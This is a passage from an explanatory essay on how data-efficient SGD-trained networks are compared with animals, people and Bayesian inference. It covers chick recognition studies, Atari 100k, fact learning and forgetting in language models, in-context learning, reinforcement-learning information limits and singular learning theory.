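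Smaller networks show more clearly what SGD contributes. An untrained 4-layer network scored 52.5%, close to chance, and reached 77.2% after training on the simulated views. The transformers, which also lack the built-in spatial assumptions, improved greatly too. In these cases most of the above-chance accuracy came from SGD, which counts against the idea that only an inherited visual system could learn to recognise an object from so narrow a set of views.

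The result's implications for relative speed are less clear. If the chick's inherited structure helps with this task, SGD compensated for a worse starting point. But that structure may instead serve functions that the classifier test leaves out, such as making the chick want to approach the object.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put 312 artificial agents into the virtual chamber, each with a small convolutional network for vision and the ability to move and turn. The agents chose their own movements during a million steps of training and were scored, like the chicks, by where they spent their time in the test. All the chicks had imprinted on their object, compared with 37% of the agents. When the object was shown from new angles, 87% of the chicks recognized it, but only 5% of the agents did. Another 21% of the agents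 preferred the wrong object, which looked more like the view they had seen in training.

The agents' rewards may help explain why they did so badly. They were rewarded for finding new or unpredictable sights, while imprinting means staying close to a familiar one. An agent could learn exactly what its object looked like and still have no reason to go to it. Pak and colleagues doubt that vision was the problem, because similar networks had passed the classifier test. They suspect that the problem lay in memory, decision-making and action.

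The later paper *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* applies the acting test to chicks that see an object against one background and must then recognise it against others. Samantha Wood (2026) says in a talk abstract that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks control "structured, domain-optimized bodies". If so, some of what evolution supplies may lie in the body and its drives rather than in knowledge of objects, and a comparison that matches only the images would not account for it.

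### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games from the 1970s and 1980s in which a program may make only 100,000 decisions per game. It makes one decision every four frames, so at 60 frames a second it gets about an hour and 50 minutes of play. The human scores come from a professional games tester who practiced each game for about two hours (Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, 2015). The program and the tester therefore had similar amounts of real play, although the tester also had a lifetime of other experience.

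EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, beats the human score on average. Researchers put the games on a common scale like this:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 0 means playing no better than pressing buttons at random, and 1 means playing as well as the human. EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the 26 games, but it beats the human on only 15 of them.

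The mean is misleading because a score can go far above 1 but hardly below 0. A program that scored 26 on one game and 0 on the other 25 would have a mean of 1, or human level. A program with fast reflexes can get a very high score in a simple shooting game because it can keep collecting points long after a person would have made a mistake. The median isn't affected by a few huge scores, but it also doesn't reflect how badly a program did on its worst games. EfficientZero V2's median would still be 1.29 if it had learned nothing on the eleven games where it fell short of the human score.

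Its failures also follow a pattern, since programs of this kind do badly when points are rare and a player has to do many things right before earning any. A person in such a game can try a key in a door because they know that keys open doors, but the program starts without that knowledge. People are far slower in experiments that disguise the game so that they can't use what they know. The 15 wins and 11 losses are therefore more informative than either average. SGD can reach human scores in two hours when the game gives frequent feedback, but it often can't when a player needs prior knowledge.

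### Learning from the same two hours many times

EfficientZero V2 gets so much out of so little play by using each moment repeatedly. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program plays the game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. SGD trains a network to compress each screen into a list of numbers. From that list and a possible action, the network also learns to predict the next list, the reward and how well the game will go from there. Together these predictions make up a learned simulator.
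3. Before each move, the program tries a small selection of actions in the simulator. It spends more simulated steps on the promising ones and then chooses the best.
4. It also returns to stored moments and repeats the search with its improved network. The new search usually finds better moves than the program knew at the time, and these become fresh targets for training.

The last step makes old experience more valuable as the program improves. If SGD makes one update per decision and draws 256 stored moments for each update, each moment is used 256 times on average. The program then gets the equivalent of about 470 hours of training, or nearly three weeks without a break, from less than two hours of play, not counting the simulated steps.

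Byrnes's objection that imagined practice should count applies fully here. By his accounting, the program had weeks of practice and the tester had two hours. In a discussion of the efficiency gap, a commenter suggested that people might also rehearse, perhaps unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes said he didn't find this plausible, though he didn't argue the point there. Without a way to measure such rehearsal, neither side can quantify the human's total practice.

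For the puzzle about Bayesian inference, however, there is a good reason not to count replay. A Bayesian learner that has updated on a game learns nothing from seeing the same recording again, because the evidence is already in its posterior. Imagined games add no evidence either, since the simulator was learned from the recordings. Replay and imagined games add only computation, so if they improve the program, its earlier updates must have left some of the information in the real games unused.

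Byrnes's way of counting also suggests that SGD wastes some of its experience when it passes over it only once, while a person who plays for two hours may not. More computation can partly make up for this. With enough of it, SGD can learn from two hours of real play about as well as a person can on more than half of these games.

### How much depends on SGD

The chick experiments include one direct test of the learning rule. Networks normally compute gradients by backpropagation, which passes error signals from the last layer back through all the earlier ones. Brains probably can't do this, at least in the same form, so Pandey and colleagues also trained convolutional networks in which each block of layers had its own loss and no error signal passed between blocks. These networks also reached the chicks' level, even when the classifier was trained on labelled images from only one range of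 angles.

They still used gradients inside each block, so this didn't test SGD against an entirely different learning rule. But if a substantial change to the rule makes so little difference, the task is probably too easy, or the images too plentiful, to show which rule learns fastest. Across the twelve ranges of angles, most networks trained using the order of the images also did well and badly on the same views as the chicks. That might mean that they learn alike, or only that some views are harder for any learner.

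The matched experiments rule out the simplest version of the slowness claim, that SGD needs thousands of times more examples than a brain on any task, regardless of what the network already knows. If that were true, the networks in the sorting experiment would still have been guessing after 216 trials, but they did at least as well as the people who learned the task.

The network may have already done the learning on ImageNet, though. An experimenter could test this by repeating the sorting task with networks pretrained on a thousand, ten thousand or a million photographs, and recording how many training images each one needed to reach 75%. If the number fell steadily from thousands to 36 as pretraining increased, the gap in this task would come from prior experience. It would still be unclear whether SGD had acquired that experience efficiently, because the people in the comparison had some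 twenty years of experience and nobody recorded what they saw.

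## How fast a trained network learns something new

A developer pretrains a network on the 40 trillion tokens only once. The trained network may then need far less data to learn one more fact or skill. In the sorting experiment, 36 pictures were enough to teach a trained network three new categories.

Developers have three main ways to teach a trained language model something new. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing SGD on new text, or they can put the material in the prompt. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

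### Remembering a sentence after one reading

SGD can store a trace of a sentence after one exposure. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, fine-tuned 19 models on 600 sentences from blog posts that were too recent to be in their training data. He paired each sentence with an unseen one and counted the model as correct if its loss was lower on the sentence it had studied. After seeing each sentence once, almost all the models did very well, even when the unseen sentence differed only by a synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". All of them were more accurate than people in a similar experiment from 1967.

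Recognition is an easy test, because a choice between two sentences requires at most one bit of memory. Orhan also gave the models the first half of each sentence and had them complete it. One exposure wasn't enough for near-perfect recall, but most models reached it after three. He had used about 20,000 runs to find the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, which can't be done for a person.

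This ability doesn't seem to depend on a huge amount of pretraining. Orhan trained a 6-billion-parameter network from scratch on only 143 million tokens, or about 107 million words, close to the number a child in a talkative household hears by age 12. The network remembered new sentences about as well as one of the same design trained on 402 billion tokens.

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, noticed something similar while fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly at the start of the second and third epochs, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2, but hardly changed during each epoch, as if the model had learned the questions from seeing them once or twice. When they varied the learning rate during the first epoch, the model later did best on questions it had seen while the rate was high. Their experiments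 were informal, but this pattern is hard to explain without memorisation.

Models memorize less readily during pretraining. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued pretraining Pythia, a family of open models, and inserted a new passage into a single batch. With 128 passages in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could later reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of the new one. SGD averages the gradient over the batch, so one passage in 128 has little influence on the update. Each passage had even less influence in Pythia's original pretraining, which used batches of 1,024.

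Huang and colleagues also examined passages that a model seemed to have memorised from very few appearances. In some cases the training data contained slightly different copies that the count had missed. In others the model could complete the passage before seeing it, because the text followed a template or a number sequence.

### From a sentence to a usable fact

Remembering a sentence isn't the same as knowing what it says. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining of OLMo, another family of open models. They then tracked the probability that the model gave to each fact, both in the original wording and in paraphrase. The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again as training moved on to other text. If R is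 the fraction of the gain (in log probability) that the model still has, its decline between steps t₁ and t₂ is roughly

ΔR ≈ −a × log (t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore forgets as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting was usually slower (the constant a was smaller) when the model saw paraphrases than when it saw identical copies.

The gains accumulate if a fact comes up again before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the interval is too long, the model may never learn the fact, no matter how long training continues. This would explain why language models learn so little about obscure subjects, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

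An exact Bayesian learner wouldn't forget like this. If the examples are independent, its posterior is the same whatever order they come in, so later examples about football can't weaken what it learned about Mars. SGD's result depends on the order, and the decay means it loses some of the evidence it has already used.

A network may need many exposures to a fact before it can use it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Orhan's models needed only three exposures to recall a sentence, but the sentences were repeated almost immediately, the learning rate suited memorisation, and the models were tested on the original wording.

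The figure of 1,000 also appears in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained networks from scratch on invented biographies. It found that a network could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if it saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if it saw each fact 100 times. These results measure how much a network can store, not how many exposures a pretrained model needs to learn one more fact.

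Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, a network that saw each useful fact 100 times could store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it could without the junk. With the same facts and training method, adding a special token to the start of every useful passage, much like a website's name, reduced the loss from a factor of twenty to a factor of two.

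### What earlier training contributes

A model learns a fact much more easily if it already has partial knowledge of that fact. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the identifier codes for 800 medical terms. It needed 2.9 epochs on average for terms it had some latent knowledge of and 11.4 for the rest. A Bayesian learner would show the same pattern, since a code with a higher prior probability needs less evidence.

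It is less clear whether broad training helps a model learn unrelated facts. Chang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo that had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and found that the later versions gained no more from each exposure than the earlier ones, although a model with 7 billion parameters gained more than one with 1 billion. But Huang and colleagues found that later versions of Pythia could reproduce longer stretches of a new passage. Both results could be right, because a better language model can predict more of a passage and so has less of it to store.

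Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a more specific benefit of early training. They trained small networks on biographies of invented people, and learning went through three phases:

1. The network learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common.
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, at the level of an ideal guesser who knew nothing about any particular person.
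3. Finally, it learned facts about individuals.

During the plateau, the network's attention layers, which move information between parts of a text, were learning to connect a person's name with the place where a detail about that person was needed. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the attention patterns of one that had finished this phase, the plateau disappeared. Much of the early training had therefore gone into attention patterns that the network used for every later fact. Starting with a small group of people and adding the others later also shortened the plateau and left the network with more knowledge at the end.

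### Why new facts push out old ones

A very simple network shows why learning one fact can damage another. Suppose that it predicts a number by multiplying each input by a parameter and adding up the results. Facts A and B have inputs x_A and x_B, and the network's prediction for B is too high by an amount e. With a squared-error loss, SGD corrects this by changing the parameters by −η × e × x_B (leaving out a constant factor). The same correction changes the prediction for A by

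−η × e × (x_A · x_B)

where the dot product x_A · x_B measures how much the two inputs overlap. The prediction for A stays the same only if the overlap is zero. A higher learning rate makes the network learn B in fewer steps, but each step also does more damage to A.

In Orhan's experiments, recall of the original sentences fell sharply within about ten updates on new text and then declined slowly. Recognition lasted much longer, and the model could still recall a few sentences almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. Orhan points out that human memory also drops quickly at first and more slowly later, so rapid forgetting isn't unique to SGD.

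A network can forget old facts faster than it learns new ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a network on facts about new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones in the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations between names and facts.

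The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. SGD then lowers the combined error on both, and a change that ruins the old facts adds to that error. Replay helped in these experiments, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. It also requires the developer to keep the old data and use extra computation to train on it again.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied training data helps a model retain new facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training data only repeated each fact, and 46% when it contained 24 varied examples of each, including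 paraphrases, questions and consequences.

Teaching the model new facts through varied examples also helped it retain an earlier one. In a separate experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. It answered about 8% of questions on the first fact correctly if the later ten were taught through repeated statements, compared with 46% if they were taught through varied examples. How the first fact was taught made no clear difference.

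When the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still had 69% of the original increase in the log probability of the sentence stating it, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that the fact is gone. O'Neill and colleagues also tried to reduce interference by forcing successive updates to overlap less. Accuracy changed only from 44.4% to 46.7%, which is within the variation between runs. The overlap was already very small, so the experiment doesn't rule out interference, but the simple formula above can't be the whole explanation.

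### Learning from the prompt

A model can use a new fact much more easily if it is in the prompt. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact there, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly, compared with 4% without it. The grading gave credit for stating the fact even if the answer missed the point of the question, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 46% above. Still, reading the fact once in the prompt seems to help at least as much as training on 24 examples.

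Prompts also help a model draw conclusions. Summarising earlier research, *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A", and that fine-tuning generalises much worse than in-context learning on reversals and syllogisms. In-context learning changes no parameters, so it does not involve SGD directly, but it depends on earlier training in which SGD produced a network that could use the information in its prompt.

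One theory of why this works treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2021. Suppose that each document in a training corpus is a series of flips of one coin, and that the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the forecast with the lowest average loss gives heads a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

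This is the Bayesian posterior prediction. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss on such a corpus must therefore make these predictions, even though its parameters no longer change. After three heads in a row, it would give the next flip a 4/5 chance of heads. In ordinary text, the hidden topic, style or task corresponds to the coin, and the prompt helps the model infer which one applies.

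If this is right, a network that SGD needs trillions of tokens to train can then learn something new from only a few examples. Training can therefore be far from Bayesian inference even if the trained network's own learning is close to it.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the theory with a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant: imagined data must not change its forecast on average. The coin example shows why. After three heads, the learner expects heads with probability 4/5. If it imagines a fourth flip landing heads, its forecast rises to 5/6, and if it imagines tails, the forecast falls to 4/6. The average is

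4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5

which is where it started. If the average had risen to 0.86, the learner would have become more confident by listening to itself.

Falck and colleagues ran this test on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three artificial tasks with known answers. The models passed the test on short runs of generated data, but in some settings their forecasts drifted over longer runs. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more examples the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

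The result is a good reason to reject exact Bayesian inference for these tasks, but it doesn't rule out every Bayesian account. Word order nearly always matters in text, so a model might reasonably give some prior probability to trends and repetition even in a list of coin flips. It would then fail the test while still following Bayes' rule. A drifting forecast doesn't show how many extra examples the model needs, either. A model could be badly inconsistent over a hundred imagined flips and still learn the coin's bias from ten real ones about as well as anybody. The models tested are also several generations old.

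### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train models to reason and to carry out long tasks. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little information it provides. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits, roughly what it takes to pick one token out of 100,000. Ord estimates that the actual figure is about 3 bits for most of training, because a well-trained model can guess most of the text.

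In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds out whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and falls to 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Even at the maximum, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 0.0001 bits per token. A task that takes a million tokens yields a hundred times less. Compared with 3 bits per token, these are reductions by factors of 30,000 and 3 million. (Ord's own summary puts the range at 1,000 to 1,000,000.)

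He checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At about 30 bits of storage per parameter, that comes to 3 bits per token. But a parameter's storage size doesn't measure how much knowledge it holds. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, GPT-4 would have kept only 0.2 bits of factual knowledge per token, and the two factors would shrink to 2,000 and 200,000, which are still very large.

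Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a proof works, for instance, is more useful to learn than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it practises, but that these gains don't transfer to other tasks as the gains from pretraining do. DeepMind's early Atari programs, for example, usually had more difficulty learning a second game after training on a first.

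Like imagined games, the tokens a model writes during an attempt take computation but aren't new data. Information per token therefore measures how much information a developer gets for the money. Sample efficiency depends on how much experience the model needs, so it has to be measured as information per attempt, which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail task.

### Hundreds of experts per skill

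Patel's strongest argument is that a pretrained model still needs a lot of help to learn each new skill. Even if evolution could explain the trillions of tokens in pretraining, he says in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, it wouldn't explain this. His evidence is mostly job advertisements. Mercor and Surge, which sell training data, recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

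The advertisements show what developers buy, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. A company that sells a model to millions of customers wants it to handle unusual documents reliably and can pay for small improvements. To measure how much a model needs, an experimenter would have to train copies of one model on examples from one, ten and a hundred experts and compare the copies with people who had studied the same examples.

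A developer can teach some of these skills more quickly, and without hiring experts, by putting the manual for a new notation or software interface in the prompt. In the Zorvathine experiment, a small example of this, one sentence was enough for the model to answer questions about a metal that doesn't exist. Sceptics object that a prompt may only direct a model to a skill it already has, and that this shouldn't count as learning. The model could already read and apply a sentence, as an educated person given a manual can, but the facts about Zorvathine were new to it.

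A more serious difference is that the model loses the material when the conversation ends. A programmer knows a new language better after a month of working with it, but a model with the manual in its prompt starts again each time, unless the developer keeps supplying notes or fine-tunes it and accepts that it will forget some of what it learned before.

Patel's case is also stronger for skills that are hard to write down. He says a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to perform complex, open-ended tasks. The person has had a lifetime of using arms, but so far no pretraining has given a network equivalent experience.

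### Animals don't have one learning speed either

Brains often learn slowly, although the comparison with them assumes that they learn quickly. *Learning, fast and slow* (Meister, 2022) estimates how many bits an animal or person gains from each experience on a range of tasks, counting only information that guides behaviour in that task. The table gives some of the paper's cases. The 0.4 bits for the steering-wheel task follow from its report that mice end up choosing the correct one of two sides 85% of the time.

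| Learner and task | Bits learned | Experiences | Bits per experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, route through a labyrinth | 9 | About 10 | 0.9 |
| Cat, escape from a puzzle box | 8 | 5 to 20 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Mouse, turn a wheel towards a picture | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0.00004 |
| Rat, tap twice 0.7 seconds apart | 0.55 | 14,000 | 0.00004 |
| Golfer, land the ball near the hole | 11 | About 180,000 | 0.00006 |

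The same species can learn one task more than 10,000 times more slowly than another. The slow tasks are unnatural, since a mouse in the wild has to find its way around but never has to turn a wheel in response to a picture. Meister emphasises that these tasks aren't more complicated, because choosing between left and right is simpler than navigating a labyrinth.

In the fast tasks, animals learn about one bit from each rewarded experience, which is also Ord's upper limit for a pass-or-fail attempt. His calculation therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning must need more attempts than an animal does. A network may get far less than one bit from each attempt, but so does a mouse at the wheel. Because mice learn the labyrinth much faster than the wheel, the choice of task could determine whether SGD looks slower or faster than a brain.

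Meister suggests that priors could explain the range. If a mouse finds it 1,000 times less plausible that a picture and a wheel are connected than that a smell predicts food, it should demand 1,000 times stronger evidence, which he thinks could account for thousands of trials. But the evidence from successive trials multiplies, so if each trial doubled the odds in favour of the rule, much as each answer did for the cut-off learner, ten extra trials would overcome a thousandfold handicap. For the handicap to add 10,000 trials, each trial would have to raise the odds by less than a tenth of a percent. A low prior alone is therefore a poor explanation, unless the mouse treats each trial as almost worthless evidence. Animals are probably also far from ideal Bayesian learners on tasks like this.

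His other explanation is mechanical. A synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects and sometimes the level of a chemical signal, whereas the gradient for one parameter in an artificial network can depend on all the others. An animal can still learn an association in one trial with this more limited rule if separate neurons already represent the two things being associated, because strengthening one synapse is then enough. Meister thinks these representations may come from the genome or from slow, unsupervised learning about the environment. If they come from learning, an animal's fast learning would depend on something much like pretraining.

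## In what sense SGD approximates Bayesian inference

We can start with a simple problem in which SGD and Bayesian inference are the same calculation.

### Estimating a mean

Suppose that measurements of some quantity scatter around an unknown mean in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of known width, and that the learner's prior for the mean is also Gaussian. When the nth measurement, x, arrives, Bayes' rule changes the learner's best estimate as follows:

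new estimate = old estimate + (x − old estimate) / (n + k)

Here k is the variance of the measurement noise divided by the variance of the prior. The prior has the same effect as k earlier measurements whose average was the initial guess, so a learner who is confident in that guess has a large k.

Now let SGD minimise half the squared error, ½ × (estimate − x)². The gradient is (estimate − x), and the update with learning rate η is

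new estimate = old estimate + η × (x − old estimate)

With η = 1/(n + k), this is the Bayesian update. SGD then has the best possible estimate after every measurement and needs only one pass through the data.

If k is 1, the first measurement moves the estimate halfway to x. A constant learning rate of 0.01 moves it only 1% of the distance. It would take about 69 measurements of the same value to move it halfway, because 0.99^69 is about one half. But a Bayesian learner with k = 99 would also move its estimate 1% of the distance on the first measurement. Its initial guess counts for as much as 99 measurements, so one new measurement should hardly change it.

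A small learning rate therefore encodes confidence in what the learner already believes. It also depends on the units of the parameters. If a parameter is expressed in millimetres instead of centimetres and the loss stays the same, the learning rate must be 100 times larger to produce the same update. So a learning rate of 0.0001 is not evidence that SGD learns more slowly than a person.

A constant learning rate does waste data in this problem, but for another reason. The estimate keeps fluctuating, with a long-run variance of η/(2 − η) times the noise variance. For η = 0.01, that is 1/199 of the noise variance, the same as for a plain average of 199 measurements. After a million measurements, the variance of the Bayesian estimate is about 5,000 times smaller. A constant rate of 0.01 would be right if the mean drifted by about 1% of the noise's standard deviation between measurements. A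 learner in that situation should forget old data, as fine-tuned language models do even when the facts haven't changed.

### SGD as a random walk around a minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, found a use for this unsettled behaviour. They consider a fixed dataset of N examples, which SGD revisits many times with a constant learning rate. The loss is the average negative log probability of an example, with a small share of the prior added to each, so the posterior is proportional to exp(−N × loss). For a single parameter θ, the argument goes like this:

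1. The gradient on a batch of S examples equals the gradient on the whole dataset plus a random error. If c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, the error has variance c/S.
2. Near a minimum at θ = 0, the loss is roughly ½aθ², where a is the curvature. Each update pulls θ towards zero by a fraction ηa and pushes it at random by η times the error.
3. Pull and push balance when θ has variance ηc/(2aS). From then on, further updates leave the distribution of θ unchanged (it is *stationary*), and it is Gaussian.
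4. The posterior near the minimum is also Gaussian, with variance 1/(aN).
5. The two variances are equal if η = 2S/(cN).

With many parameters, the formula for the best single learning rate has the same form, but c is the average variance over all the parameters. When estimating the mean with one measurement per batch, the formula gives η = 2/N. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore suits a dataset of 200 measurements, and a larger dataset needs a smaller rate.

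Changing the learning rate can change the size of SGD's random walk but not its shape. The data may constrain one combination of parameters tightly and another only loosely, which makes the posterior long and thin. But if the model is correct and the dataset is large, SGD's distribution is round. Mandt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, SGD samples the posterior exactly if each gradient is multiplied by a suitable matrix instead of a single number.

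They fitted simple regression models to three real datasets and measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On 45,730 protein structures, using the matrix reduced the divergence from about 1,001 to 1.8. Giving each parameter its own learning rate, which is roughly what Adam does, reduced it only to 678. The protein model had just eight input features, whereas for a network with a billion parameters the matrix would have 10^18 entries.

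### Adding noise on purpose

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, changes SGD so that it samples from the posterior by design. Its update is

new θ = old θ − (η/2) × N × g + √η × z

where g is the batch gradient, with the prior included, and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The variance that the batches contribute shrinks with η², while the deliberate noise shrinks only with η. At a small enough learning rate, the deliberate noise dominates, and because the experimenter knows its exact size and shape, the balance between pull and push gives the posterior. At any practical learning rate the distribution is a little too wide, and at a tiny one the parameters take very long to explore it.

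Ordinary training adds no such noise, so theorems about Langevin dynamics apply to SGD only to the extent that its batch noise resembles Langevin noise. *No Free Lunch for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Pillai, Smith and Zaman, 2024) proves that even with the added noise, SGLD gives very poor samples for many posteriors until it has seen each example about once on average. Mandt and colleagues argue that no method of this type can produce more than one independent sample per pass through the data. Both limits concern computation on a given dataset, and neither implies that SGD needs a larger dataset than Bayesian inference.

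### What changes in pretraining

Developers usually pretrain a language model in roughly one pass over its data, lowering the learning rate towards the end. This breaks several assumptions behind the random walk.

| Assumption | In one-pass pretraining |
|---|---|
| SGD revisits a fixed dataset | Fails, because nearly every batch is new |
| The learning rate is constant | Fails, because developers lower it |
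| The loss curves upwards in every direction | Fails, because many directions are flat |
| The parameters reach a stationary distribution | Doubtful, especially in nearly flat directions |
| The gradient noise is Gaussian and constant | Plausible at most late in training |
| Batches are small compared with the dataset | Holds: 10 million tokens out of 40 trillion |

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes small steps, small batches and slowly varying noise in order to treat SGD as a posterior sampler. Pretraining may meet all three conditions for a while near the end. But each batch contains new text, so SGD has no fixed dataset to fit and therefore no fixed posterior to sample. Its random walk also shrinks towards a point as the learning rate falls.

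A falling learning rate is compatible with Bayesian inference, since the exact solution for the mean has one too. It makes SGD's final parameters an estimate, like the Bayesian learner's best guess, so we can judge them by how accurate they are for the number of examples. Mandt and colleagues rederive the classical result that once SGD is in a bowl-shaped region, averaging its successive parameters gives an estimate whose error depends on the number of examples processed and not on the learning rate. No other method that uses only stochastic gradients does better. If the model is correct and there are many examples, the averaged estimate is also as accurate as Bayesian inference to leading order.

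Small gradient steps therefore needn't waste data once the network has reached the right region. If SGD wastes a lot of data, it must do so while searching for that region. Mandt and colleagues say their assumptions often fail during this search. On some problems, the search needs far more data than Bayesian inference does.

### The volume argument

A network's loss has many minima, and the random-walk argument covers only the one that SGD ends up in. A different argument concerns which functions SGD is likely to find. Suppose we draw a network's parameters at random many times and keep only the networks that label every training example correctly. If the labels contain no errors, the remaining functions appear with exactly their posterior probabilities, because we drew each function in proportion to its prior and discarded only those that don't fit the data. A function that occupies more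 of parameter space has a higher prior, and so a higher posterior if it fits.

A very small model shows how such a prior can arise without anyone choosing it. If the model predicts a × b × x, with a and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the slope ab is within 0.01 of zero in 5.6% of draws. If a single parameter drawn the same way replaces the product, this happens in only 1% of draws. Both models have the same range of possible slopes, but the product makes nearly flat lines more likely.

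Large networks can't be trained by drawing weights at random, because almost no draw would fit the data, so SGD follows the gradient to a fit. Supporters of the volume argument expect SGD to find functions in roughly the same proportions as random draws that fit, because a path from a random start is more likely to run into a large region of weight space than a small one. This is plausible but not proven, since a large region could lie behind a barrier and a small one could be downhill from nearly everywhere. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler from measurements of how well the proportions match.

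If SGD sampled exactly from the Bayesian posterior, it would waste very little data. Suppose we estimate a mean from n measurements with noise variance σ². The Bayesian estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A single random draw from the posterior adds another σ²/n, so it needs twice as many measurements to be as accurate. That factor of two is negligible in a dispute about factors of thousands.

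### Why two Bayesian learners can need different amounts of data

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, connects volume to the number of examples. It applies to models like neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Take the settings whose expected loss is within t of the best possible, and let V(t) be their share of parameter space, weighted by the prior. As t approaches zero,

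V(t) ∝ t^λ

The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly this volume shrinks. In a model with d parameters and a single bowl-shaped minimum, λ is d/2. In the model whose slope is the product of two parameters, a and b, λ is ½ when the true slope is zero, instead of the 1 that d/2 would give.

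A rough calculation shows why λ sets the speed of Bayesian learning. After n examples, the data can't yet distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The prior probability of being that close to the best is V(1/n), or about n^−λ. A Bayesian learner's total surprise therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the best setting from the start by about λ × log n. The next example adds the difference between λ log (n + 1) and λ log n, so

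excess loss ≈ λ / n

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, give this as the leading term for Bayesian prediction when the network can represent the truth. Two Bayesian learners with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ reach the same excess loss when

n₁ / n₂ = λ₁ / λ₂

The ratio can be large, as it was for the two learners labelling a line of objects. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives an example with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs. One learner fixes the weights into the hidden units at random values and applies Bayes' rule only to the output weights, while the other applies it to all the weights.

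| | Hidden weights fixed | Hidden weights learned |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to learn | 1 million | 2 million |
| λ | 500,000 | At most about 13,737 |
| Examples for an excess loss of 0.01 | 50 million | At most about 1.4 million |

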